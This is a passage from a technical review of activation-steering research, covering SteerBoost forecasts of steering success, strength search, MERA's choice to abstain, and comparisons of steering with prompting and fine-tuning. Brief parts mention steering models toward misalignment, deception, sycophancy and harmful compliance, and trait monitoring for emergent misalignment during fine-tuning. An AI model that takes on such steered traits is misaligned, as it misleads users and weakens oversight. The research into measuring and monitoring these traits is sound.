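The other features include the length of the change, the cosine between the steered and unsteered activations, and how these quantities develop from the first token to the sixth. SteerBoost also uses the strength and length of the steering vector. Boosted decision trees turn all these numbers into a forecast. Each tree applies a series of cutoffs to the features, and each new tree corrects errors from the earlier ones.

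For mean-difference vectors, the first two tokens account for over 75% of the features' importance, measured by how much the cutoffs on each feature improve the forecast. A version that uses only those two tokens might be almost as accurate as the full one, because features from different tokens probably overlap a lot. Once the trees have used the first token, the sixth may add little. The 75% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the accuracy two tokens would give.

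### Accuracy on familiar and unseen concepts

Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and set aside the other 30. They score it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of forecasts of that outcome that are right, and recall, the share of actual cases of that outcome that SteerBoost forecasts correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

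With mean-difference vectors, SteerBoost reached about 0.80 on new prompts for familiar concepts. Fan and colleagues reported about 0.72 for unseen concepts, although their breakdown by model gives 0.69 to 0.72. The table compares the full predictor with one that needs no steered run because it uses only the strength and the length of the vector.

| Model and vector | Familiar, all features | Familiar, length and strength | Unseen, all features | Unseen, length and strength |
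|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mean difference | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mean difference | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean difference | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B, probe | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The scores on familiar concepts overstate how much the early tokens help. Each concept has one steering vector, so the vector's length nearly identifies the concept, and the trees can learn which strengths work for it. On Llama, this information alone gives most of the accuracy for mean-difference vectors and beats the full predictor for probe vectors. It doesn't help with new concepts, so the 0.08 to 0.17 that the short steered run adds to the score there is the best estimate of what the early tokens contribute.

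SteerBoost is best at recognizing attempts that are too strong, finding 87% to 93% of them. It finds 68% to 77% of attempts that are too weak, but also mislabels 20% to 37% of successful attempts as too weak. The counts below are invented to match these rates for 100 attempts.

| Actual outcome | Forecast too weak | Forecast success | Forecast too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 30 | 10 | 0 |
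| Success | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Too strong | 1 | 3 | 36 |

The macro-F1 here is 0.76, but only 13 of the 26 forecasts of success are right. That is much better than picking attempts at random, which would succeed 20% of the time. A forecast of success is a good reason to try a setting first, but someone still has to check the reply.

Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor, a linear classifier that takes one steered activation as input. With the best token and layer chosen in hindsight, it was competitive with SteerBoost on familiar concepts and beat it for probe vectors. On unseen concepts it lost 9 to 13 points out of 100. A raw activation depends on the particular concept and prompt, whereas SteerBoost measures angles relative to the vector in use, so its angles carry over better to new concepts.

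An earlier study, *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), used the model's output probabilities to measure how many next tokens had substantial probability and whether steering brought the predictions closer to the words the vector promotes. Together with steering strength, these signals explained 47% to 54% of the variance in the steering score, depending on the judge. But the study summarized the signals over all 30 tokens of each output, so the result is closer to grading a finished text than to forecasting one. It also covered only nine concepts and two Gemma models.

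*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that steering outcomes on single inputs are hard to predict. It attributes this to inputs mixing the target concept with other concepts in different proportions, so the same vector affects each input differently. SteerBoost doesn't refute this, because its forecasts use the first generated tokens, which already show part of the effect.

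### Searching for a strength

Fan and colleagues mainly propose using SteerBoost to choose the steering strength for each prompt. It ranks all 45 strengths by their predicted chance of success, and the model then writes full replies in that order until the judge accepts one. With up to 20 full replies per prompt, this method reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while decoding about 11% as many tokens.

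Nobody needs to keep searching after a success, so an exhaustive search is an easy baseline to beat. Trying the strengths from lowest to highest and stopping at the first success is more realistic, and SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as that. (The counts include the short steered runs but not the unsteered passes, which decode nothing.)

A search in random order would be a harder baseline to beat, but Fan and colleagues don't include one. If 8 of the 45 strengths work for a prompt, close to the average in ASTEER, a random search takes an average of 46/9, or about 5, attempts to find one, which is also about 11% of an exhaustive search. This comparison is rough because the number of workable strengths varies widely. With only 2 workable strengths, a random search takes about 15 attempts on average, and a good forecast could avoid most of them. SteerBoost is likely to be most useful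 for concepts that work only in a narrow range of strengths.

### What the forecasts cost

Unlike agreement and separation, SteerBoost can distinguish a prompt that needs more strength from one that needs less. It requires a separate forecast for every prompt and strength, and a large collection of labeled steering attempts on other concepts. It also requires access to the model's activations, which anyone who steers already has.

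Collecting the labeled attempts takes the most compute, about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and vector type. For mean-difference vectors, 120 concepts, 50 prompts and 45 strengths make 270,000 replies. An exhaustive search for one new concept on 50 prompts takes 2,250 replies. SteerBoost saves about 2,000 of these, so it makes up for the replies used in training after roughly 135 concepts. Compared with searching upward from the lowest strength, it needs over 700 concepts to do so. A smaller training set might work nearly as well, but for now the method suits someone who plans to steer one model in a great many ways.

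In a test on Qwen, a predictor trained on one kind of vector kept some of its accuracy on the other, so a new steering method may not require training a predictor from scratch. A new setting might require it, because all 50 prompts in ASTEER are single instructions and the strength a model needs can change when it works as an agent with tools. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found that Gemma-3-12B, working as an agent, reached half of the maximum effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more strength than in chat. SteerBoost might detect such a shift in the activations, but its training data on strength comes from ordinary instructions.

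The tests also used only small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models sometimes correct themselves partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while still being steered. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of replies. A forecast from the first few tokens may miss such a correction. These corrections are too rare to affect many forecasts, but instructing the model to get back on track after drifting off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

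### Deciding not to steer

If no strength is likely to work, the best choice may be to leave the model alone. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, built a method around this option, called MERA, which steers a model away from wrong answers. They train a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict the model's error from an activation $a$. MERA then makes the smallest change that brings the predicted error down to a threshold $\tau$:

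$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w\cdot a \le \tau,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\tau - w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w & \text{if } w\cdot a > \tau. \end{cases}$$

If the threshold is 0.4, the method leaves an activation with a predicted error of 0.3 unchanged and shifts one with a predicted error of 0.7 just enough to lower that error to 0.4. It therefore does not steer where the model already seems likely to be right.

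It can also abstain from a whole task. Hedström and colleagues try ten thresholds on labeled examples and steer only if the best one raises accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $K$ is the number of thresholds, $N$ the number of examples and $\delta$ the accepted risk of being wrong. With ten thresholds and a risk of 1%, the gain has to exceed 8.7 percentage points for 500 examples and 2.8 for 5,000. A small calibration set will thus lead MERA to abstain even when steering would help a little. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy on inputs like the calibration examples, so steering can still turn individual right answers into wrong ones.

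The tests covered six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, five classification datasets and two ways of reading the answer. MERA raised accuracy in 24 of the 60 cases, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in 2. On the two sets of exam questions, accuracy stayed the same in 19 of 24 cases. MERA's caution is worthwhile because steering at a fixed strength with the weights of an ordinary classifier sometimes reduced accuracy to zero.

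MERA makes its decision about a task by testing steering on labeled examples of that task, while SteerBoost needs labels only for other concepts. SteerBoost could also be used to abstain when it predicts a low chance of success at every strength, but Fan and colleagues tested it only for guiding a search.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA is also less well suited to free text, because it relies on a known error for each training example. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used MERA to reduce toxic language. In most settings, the model lost more general knowledge with MERA than with a rival method for the same reduction in toxicity.

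*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) sets the steering strength before the model generates any text. It compares the activation at the last prompt token with the contrastive data, weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts and turns it off on the most unfamiliar ones. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a classifier to check each new token during generation. If the text departs from the desired behavior, the method goes back a few tokens and steers from there.

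Like SteerBoost, *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* uses short steered runs. It adds steered layers one at a time and stops when another layer no longer helps. On 155 of 206 inputs where the model leaned strongly against the target answer, it still gave the wrong answer under every method of choosing layers, including methods that were given the right answer. The steering strengths followed two preset schedules, so stronger steering might have changed some of these answers.

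## Whether behaviors that resist steering also resist prompting and fine-tuning

When steering fails on a behavior, a developer can still prompt or fine-tune the model. Those methods should also work poorly if the model barely represents the behavior, but they may succeed easily if steering failed because it adds one fixed vector. Comparisons with prompting mostly support the second explanation. The evidence on fine-tuning is more limited and mixed, partly because the largest comparison reports only averages over many concepts.

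### What the two explanations predict

If some behaviors resist steering because the model represents them weakly, they should also resist prompting and fine-tuning. Ranking the same behaviors by how well each method works on them should then give clearly positive correlations between every pair of methods. The correlations with fine-tuning should be somewhat weaker, because enough training can teach a model something it didn't know.

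The rival explanation is that some behaviors resist steering because CAA adds the same vector at every token, whatever the context. A prompt lets the model recall facts about Marie Curie and use them where they fit. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effect can also depend on the context. If this explanation is right, the ranking of behaviors by difficulty should be different for steering than for prompting or fine-tuning, whose rankings might still be similar.

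Measurement problems can hide a real correlation or create a false one. Noise pulls a correlation toward zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of the same measurement. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.4. A badly written test has the opposite effect. If its questions hardly bring out the behavior, every method scores low on it, however well the model represents the behavior.

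### Four categories and a correlation of −0.8

Bas and Novak report average trait scores for both prompting and steering on Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompt is a single sentence that tells the model who it is, followed by the question.

| Category | Prompted | Steered | Prompted rank | Steered rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Persona archetypes | 88.7 | 67.1 | 2 | 3 |
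| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 69.4 | 71.3 | 4 | 2 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18, so the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = -0.8.$$

The categories that are easiest to prompt appear to be the hardest to steer, but there are only four categories. Of their 24 possible orderings, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce a result this strong one time in three.

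The top three prompted scores are also within 1.2 points of one another, probably because they are close to the highest score the judge will give. Small errors could easily change their order, and the correlation ranges from −0.8 to 0.4 depending on that order. The published order gives −0.8. If the three scores are treated as tied, the correlation is −0.26. The Pearson correlation is −0.10.

Refusals add another uncertainty, because Bas and Novak treat them as missing scores. If Llama declined 30 of 100 requests to act deceptively and averaged 69.4 on the rest, counting the refusals as zero would lower its average to 48.6. A low prompted score for misalignment may therefore come from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse behavior it represents well.

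Scores for individual behaviors would be more informative, but the paper mostly charts the difference between the steered and prompted scores. A difference sometimes sets limits on the scores themselves. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, so the prompted score must have been below 40. For Marie Curie and for doctors, steering scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting, so the steered scores can't have been above 60. These cases fit the idea that each method has its own difficulties, but they are weak evidence, since an incoherent steered reply can look like hallucination and the caption of one chart lists Llama-2-70B as the prompted model. The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no results for it.

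### Exact wording is hard to steer and easy to prompt

Xu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison using SteerEval, the benchmark whose targets narrow from a broad aim to a manner of expression to an exact string. If the model itself had trouble producing exact strings, prompting should get worse on them too. The table averages scores across the three domains (language features, personality and sentiment). Each score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, fluency and instruction following, on a scale from 0 to 4.

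| Model | Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean difference | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained vector | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
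| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean difference | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained vector | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

Prompting and steering work about equally well for broad aims. For exact wording, steering with mean differences fails almost completely, while prompting scores barely change on Gemma and are at their best on Qwen. Prompting scores drop clearly only on Llama, and the drop comes from language features, where the concept score was 1.89. Adding three examples to the prompt raised it to 2.86. The contrast between steering and prompting on exact wording is strong evidence against a shared cause of resistance to both. It is unsurprising, because a prompt that asks for "hooray" contains the word, and the model only has to copy it.

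Xu and colleagues publish averages over eight concepts, so readers cannot use the paper to correlate the methods across individual concepts. Across the nine combinations of domain and level, the rank correlation between prompting and mean-difference steering is −0.14 on Gemma, −0.43 on Qwen and 0.26 on Llama. With nine points, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The benchmark has no fine-tuned models, since the trained vectors do not change the model's parameters.

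*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a change to the model's activations and trains a simpler intervention to reproduce that change. The intervention uses one direction, as a fixed vector does, but its strength varies from token to token. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on personas. Prompting still did better on complex instructions, such as those in the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, because one direction couldn't represent the change the prompt makes. So some behaviors probably resist CAA because it applies its vector at a constant strength, and others because they need more than one direction.

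### AxBench publishes averages

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison that includes fine-tuning. It uses descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features as concepts, with 500 for each of four combinations of model and layer. The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept. A judge scored the replies much as in SteerEval, but on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Mean score | Win rate against sparse-autoencoder steering |
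|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 50.0% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that it adds to the existing weights. LoReFT instead trains a change to the activations, confined to a few directions, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction. The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 concepts on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, so their average isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

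Prompting and fine-tuning clearly do better than steering on average, but that doesn't show whether they do poorly on the same concepts as steering. Here are three invented concepts with two possible sets of steering scores.

| Concept | Prompt | Steering, case 1 | Steering, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In both cases, steering averages 0.2 and prompting outperforms steering on every concept, but the rank correlation between the two methods is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

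Per-concept scores must exist, because the win rates compare methods one concept at a time. Someone with those scores could compute the correlations without running a model, but noise would make the results hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues score each concept on only five test instructions, after using another five to choose the steering strength. A zero on any of the three scales also makes the harmonic mean zero. Mean-difference steering averages 0.239, so many concepts probably tie at zero under that method, and a ranking can't separate them.

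A low score for a concept can also result from how the researchers chose its vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labeled sparse-autoencoder features with a supervised procedure, and those features scored almost as well as LoRA on AxBench. A correlation between LoRA scores and the original autoencoder scores would therefore partly reflect how accurate the original feature labels were.

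*From Weights to Activations* (2026) finds that researchers mostly compare steering with prompting or other steering methods, and rarely with fine-tuning. Some of the existing comparisons are too small to answer this question. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B a new word for each of two styles, short answers and answers for children, by training only that word's input vector. They then compared the new words with prompting and LoRA. The table shows how much of the gap between the ordinary model and the training examples each method closed.

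| Style | Prompt | New word | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 94.8% | 95.5% | −16.5% |
| Answers for children | 85.7% | 69.2% | 60.3% |

LoRA did badly on short answers because some replies repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Its median reply closed 86.9% of the gap, and by that measure all three methods did better on short answers than on the other style. But a rank correlation over two concepts can only be 1 or −1. Park and colleagues also scored one style by counting words and the other with a judge, and they didn't tune the LoRA training.

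### Animals that neither steering nor fine-tuning could transfer

The best trait-by-trait link between steering and fine-tuning comes from an unusual kind of training called subliminal learning. A teacher model given an instruction such as "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out any reference to cats, then fine-tune a student model, a copy of the original, on the numbers. The student then often names cats as its favorite animal.

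Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the student picks up the teacher's preference for an animal mainly by learning a steering vector. They computed a vector for each of 16 animals by taking the difference between activations under an instruction to love that animal and under a neutral instruction. They then steered the original model with each vector and separately trained a student for each animal. On Qwen2.5-7B, how often the steered model named the animal correlated at 0.752 with how often the student did. With 16 animals, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Neither steering nor subliminal learning ever worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student didn't pick up the preference after two passes over the training data. It did after ten.

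Blank and colleagues suggest that the model represents some animals too weakly, which would be a shared cause of resistance to steering and fine-tuning. However, the numbers used in this kind of training contain no reference to the animal, so if the vector can't bring out the preference, the student has almost no other way to acquire it. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers that name raccoons might still work. Comparing the animals' scores under the original instruction would help test whether weak representation is the cause. If "You love raccoons" reliably makes the teacher choose raccoons, the model can represent the preference and the vector has failed to capture it.

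In a second experiment, the teacher received a steering vector instead of an instruction. Students always learned the vector's direction, even when it was random, but their behavior changed noticeably only when the vector could also steer the original model. They didn't pick up baby talk or Gen Z slang, whose vectors had worked on less than 20% of prompts. Fine-tuning can evidently move a model's activations along a direction that later layers hardly use, the same failure the first-order formula predicts for steering.

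### Forecasting what fine-tuning will change

If steering and fine-tuning often use the same directions, a steering vector should help forecast the effects of training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persona Vectors*, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. When fine-tuning strengthened one of these traits, the model's activations tended to move along that trait's vector. To forecast the change before training, they compare each training answer $y_i$ with the model's own answer $y_i'$ to the same question:

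$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right]\cdot\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}.$$

Suppose the training answers average 3 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 2, and training should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers also average 3, training should have little effect on its sycophancy, however sycophantic the training answers are.

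This forecast compares datasets for a given trait. It doesn't show whether traits that steer badly also train badly, and three traits would be too few to find out. General side effects of training could also distort the forecast. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measured the direction in which fine-tuning on each of 24 traits moved the activations. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarities, and a single component shared by every trait made up about half of each direction's length. Any fine-tuning could therefore cause some of the movement along a trait's vector.

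Other researchers are extending the idea. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven trait directions at every training checkpoint. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to individual questions will be afterward.

### Traits that resist examples

The same study of 24 traits also lists the traits that each method failed to strengthen. The methods were a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own replies according to a judge's trait score. A method failed if the trait's score rose by less than 0.2 standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The table covers Qwen3.5-9B, the only model on which the researchers tried all four methods, and leaves out the 16 traits that every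 method strengthened.

| Trait | System prompt | Eight examples | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | worked | failed | failed | worked |
| Caring about the user | worked | failed | failed | worked |
| Neuroticism | worked | failed | failed | worked |
| Caring about animals | worked | failed | failed | failed |
| Honesty and humility | worked | worked | failed | worked |
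| Taste for risk | worked | failed | worked | worked |
| Compliance with harmful requests | failed | failed | worked | worked |
| Utilitarian ethics | worked | worked | worked | failed |

Prompting with examples failed on six traits and fine-tuning failed on five, with four traits in common. If the failures were unrelated, an overlap of one or two would be typical, and an overlap of four or more would occur less than 1% of the time. So one form of prompting and one form of fine-tuning tend to fail on the same traits.

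The model's representation of these traits probably doesn't explain the failures, because the system prompt strengthened all four traits and reinforcement learning strengthened three. Both failing methods draw their examples from the same training set, so neither would work if those examples express a trait no more strongly than Qwen already does. This is plausible for agreeableness and caring about the user, which chat models tend to show anyway. Fine-tuning has a further problem, because training Qwen on other traits lowered its score for caring about the user by 0.99 on average. Training on caring has to make up for that loss before it can raise the score.

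By contrast, compliance with harmful requests resisted both kinds of prompt but changed under both kinds of training, as we would expect if safety training had taught the model to resist instructions. The study doesn't include activation steering, but its results suggest that if researchers compute steering vectors from the same examples they use for fine-tuning, weak examples could make both methods fail on the same traits.

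### How far a prompt can move a persona

It may already be possible to compare prompting and CAA directly, because researchers have measured both on much the same behaviors. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested six chat models on 32 personas from Model-Written Evaluations, the source of most of the datasets on which Tan and colleagues tested steering. The researchers put one or more statements typical of a persona into the system prompt as principles to follow, then asked the model whether it would say other statements from the same persona.

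Their steerability index compares the model's distribution of answers before prompting, $p$, and after it, $p_k$, with the distributions in which every answer fits the persona, $\hat p^+$, or opposes it, $\hat p^-$:

$$\gamma^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat p^+) - W(p_k, \hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+, \hat p^-)}.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. For narrow distributions, the index is roughly the change in the share of answers that fit the persona. If prompting raises that share from 80% to 95% for one persona and from 20% to 50% for another, the indices are 0.15 and 0.30. The first persona ranks lower even though prompting closed three quarters of its gap to 100%, compared with three eighths for the second.

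The index therefore depends on how much room the unprompted model's starting point leaves for a shift. With one statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.22 toward the personas and 0.56 away from them. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limits they found partly to skewed starting points and partly to real resistance in one direction. Skewed starting points could account for much of the difference in Llama-3-8B. A shift of 0.56 away from the personas is possible only if the model starts at about 0.56 or higher, which leaves room for a shift of at most about 0.44 toward them.

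Personas about ethics and philosophy moved furthest toward the target in all six models, while those about AI risks moved least in five. Comparing these results with CAA requires prompting and CAA scores for each persona on the same model. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured CAA slopes on newer Llama models, so much of this work may already be done. The slope combines movement toward and away from a behavior, so the comparison should use either the average of the two prompt indices or separate slopes for positive and negative steering strengths.

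### A matched experiment

To settle the question, a study would apply every method to the same behaviors on the same model, with the same training examples, test questions and judge. It would give each method the same number of tuning trials and count refusals as failures. It would score each method by how much of the gap between the unmodified model's score and the maximum it closes, so that behaviors the model already shows don't look resistant. With 50 behaviors, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two methods' scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. With AxBench's 500 concepts, the interval would narrow to 0.43 to 0.56.

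Each behavior would also need two independently written sets of examples and questions. If steering on the first set and fine-tuning on the second work poorly for the same behaviors, bad data can't be the reason, and weak representation is a more likely one. If the two methods' results correlate only when both use the same set, the data are the cause. Comparing each method's results across the two sets would measure its reliability, which the researchers need to correct the other correlations for noise.

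The study could also include methods between CAA and fine-tuning, such as a trained vector, a vector whose strength varies by token, and a change along several directions. If a behavior resists CAA but responds to a trained vector, CAA estimated its direction badly. If it responds only to a change along several directions, it is too complex for any single vector. If it resists every method until the model is trained on many new examples of it, the model probably didn't represent it well to begin with.
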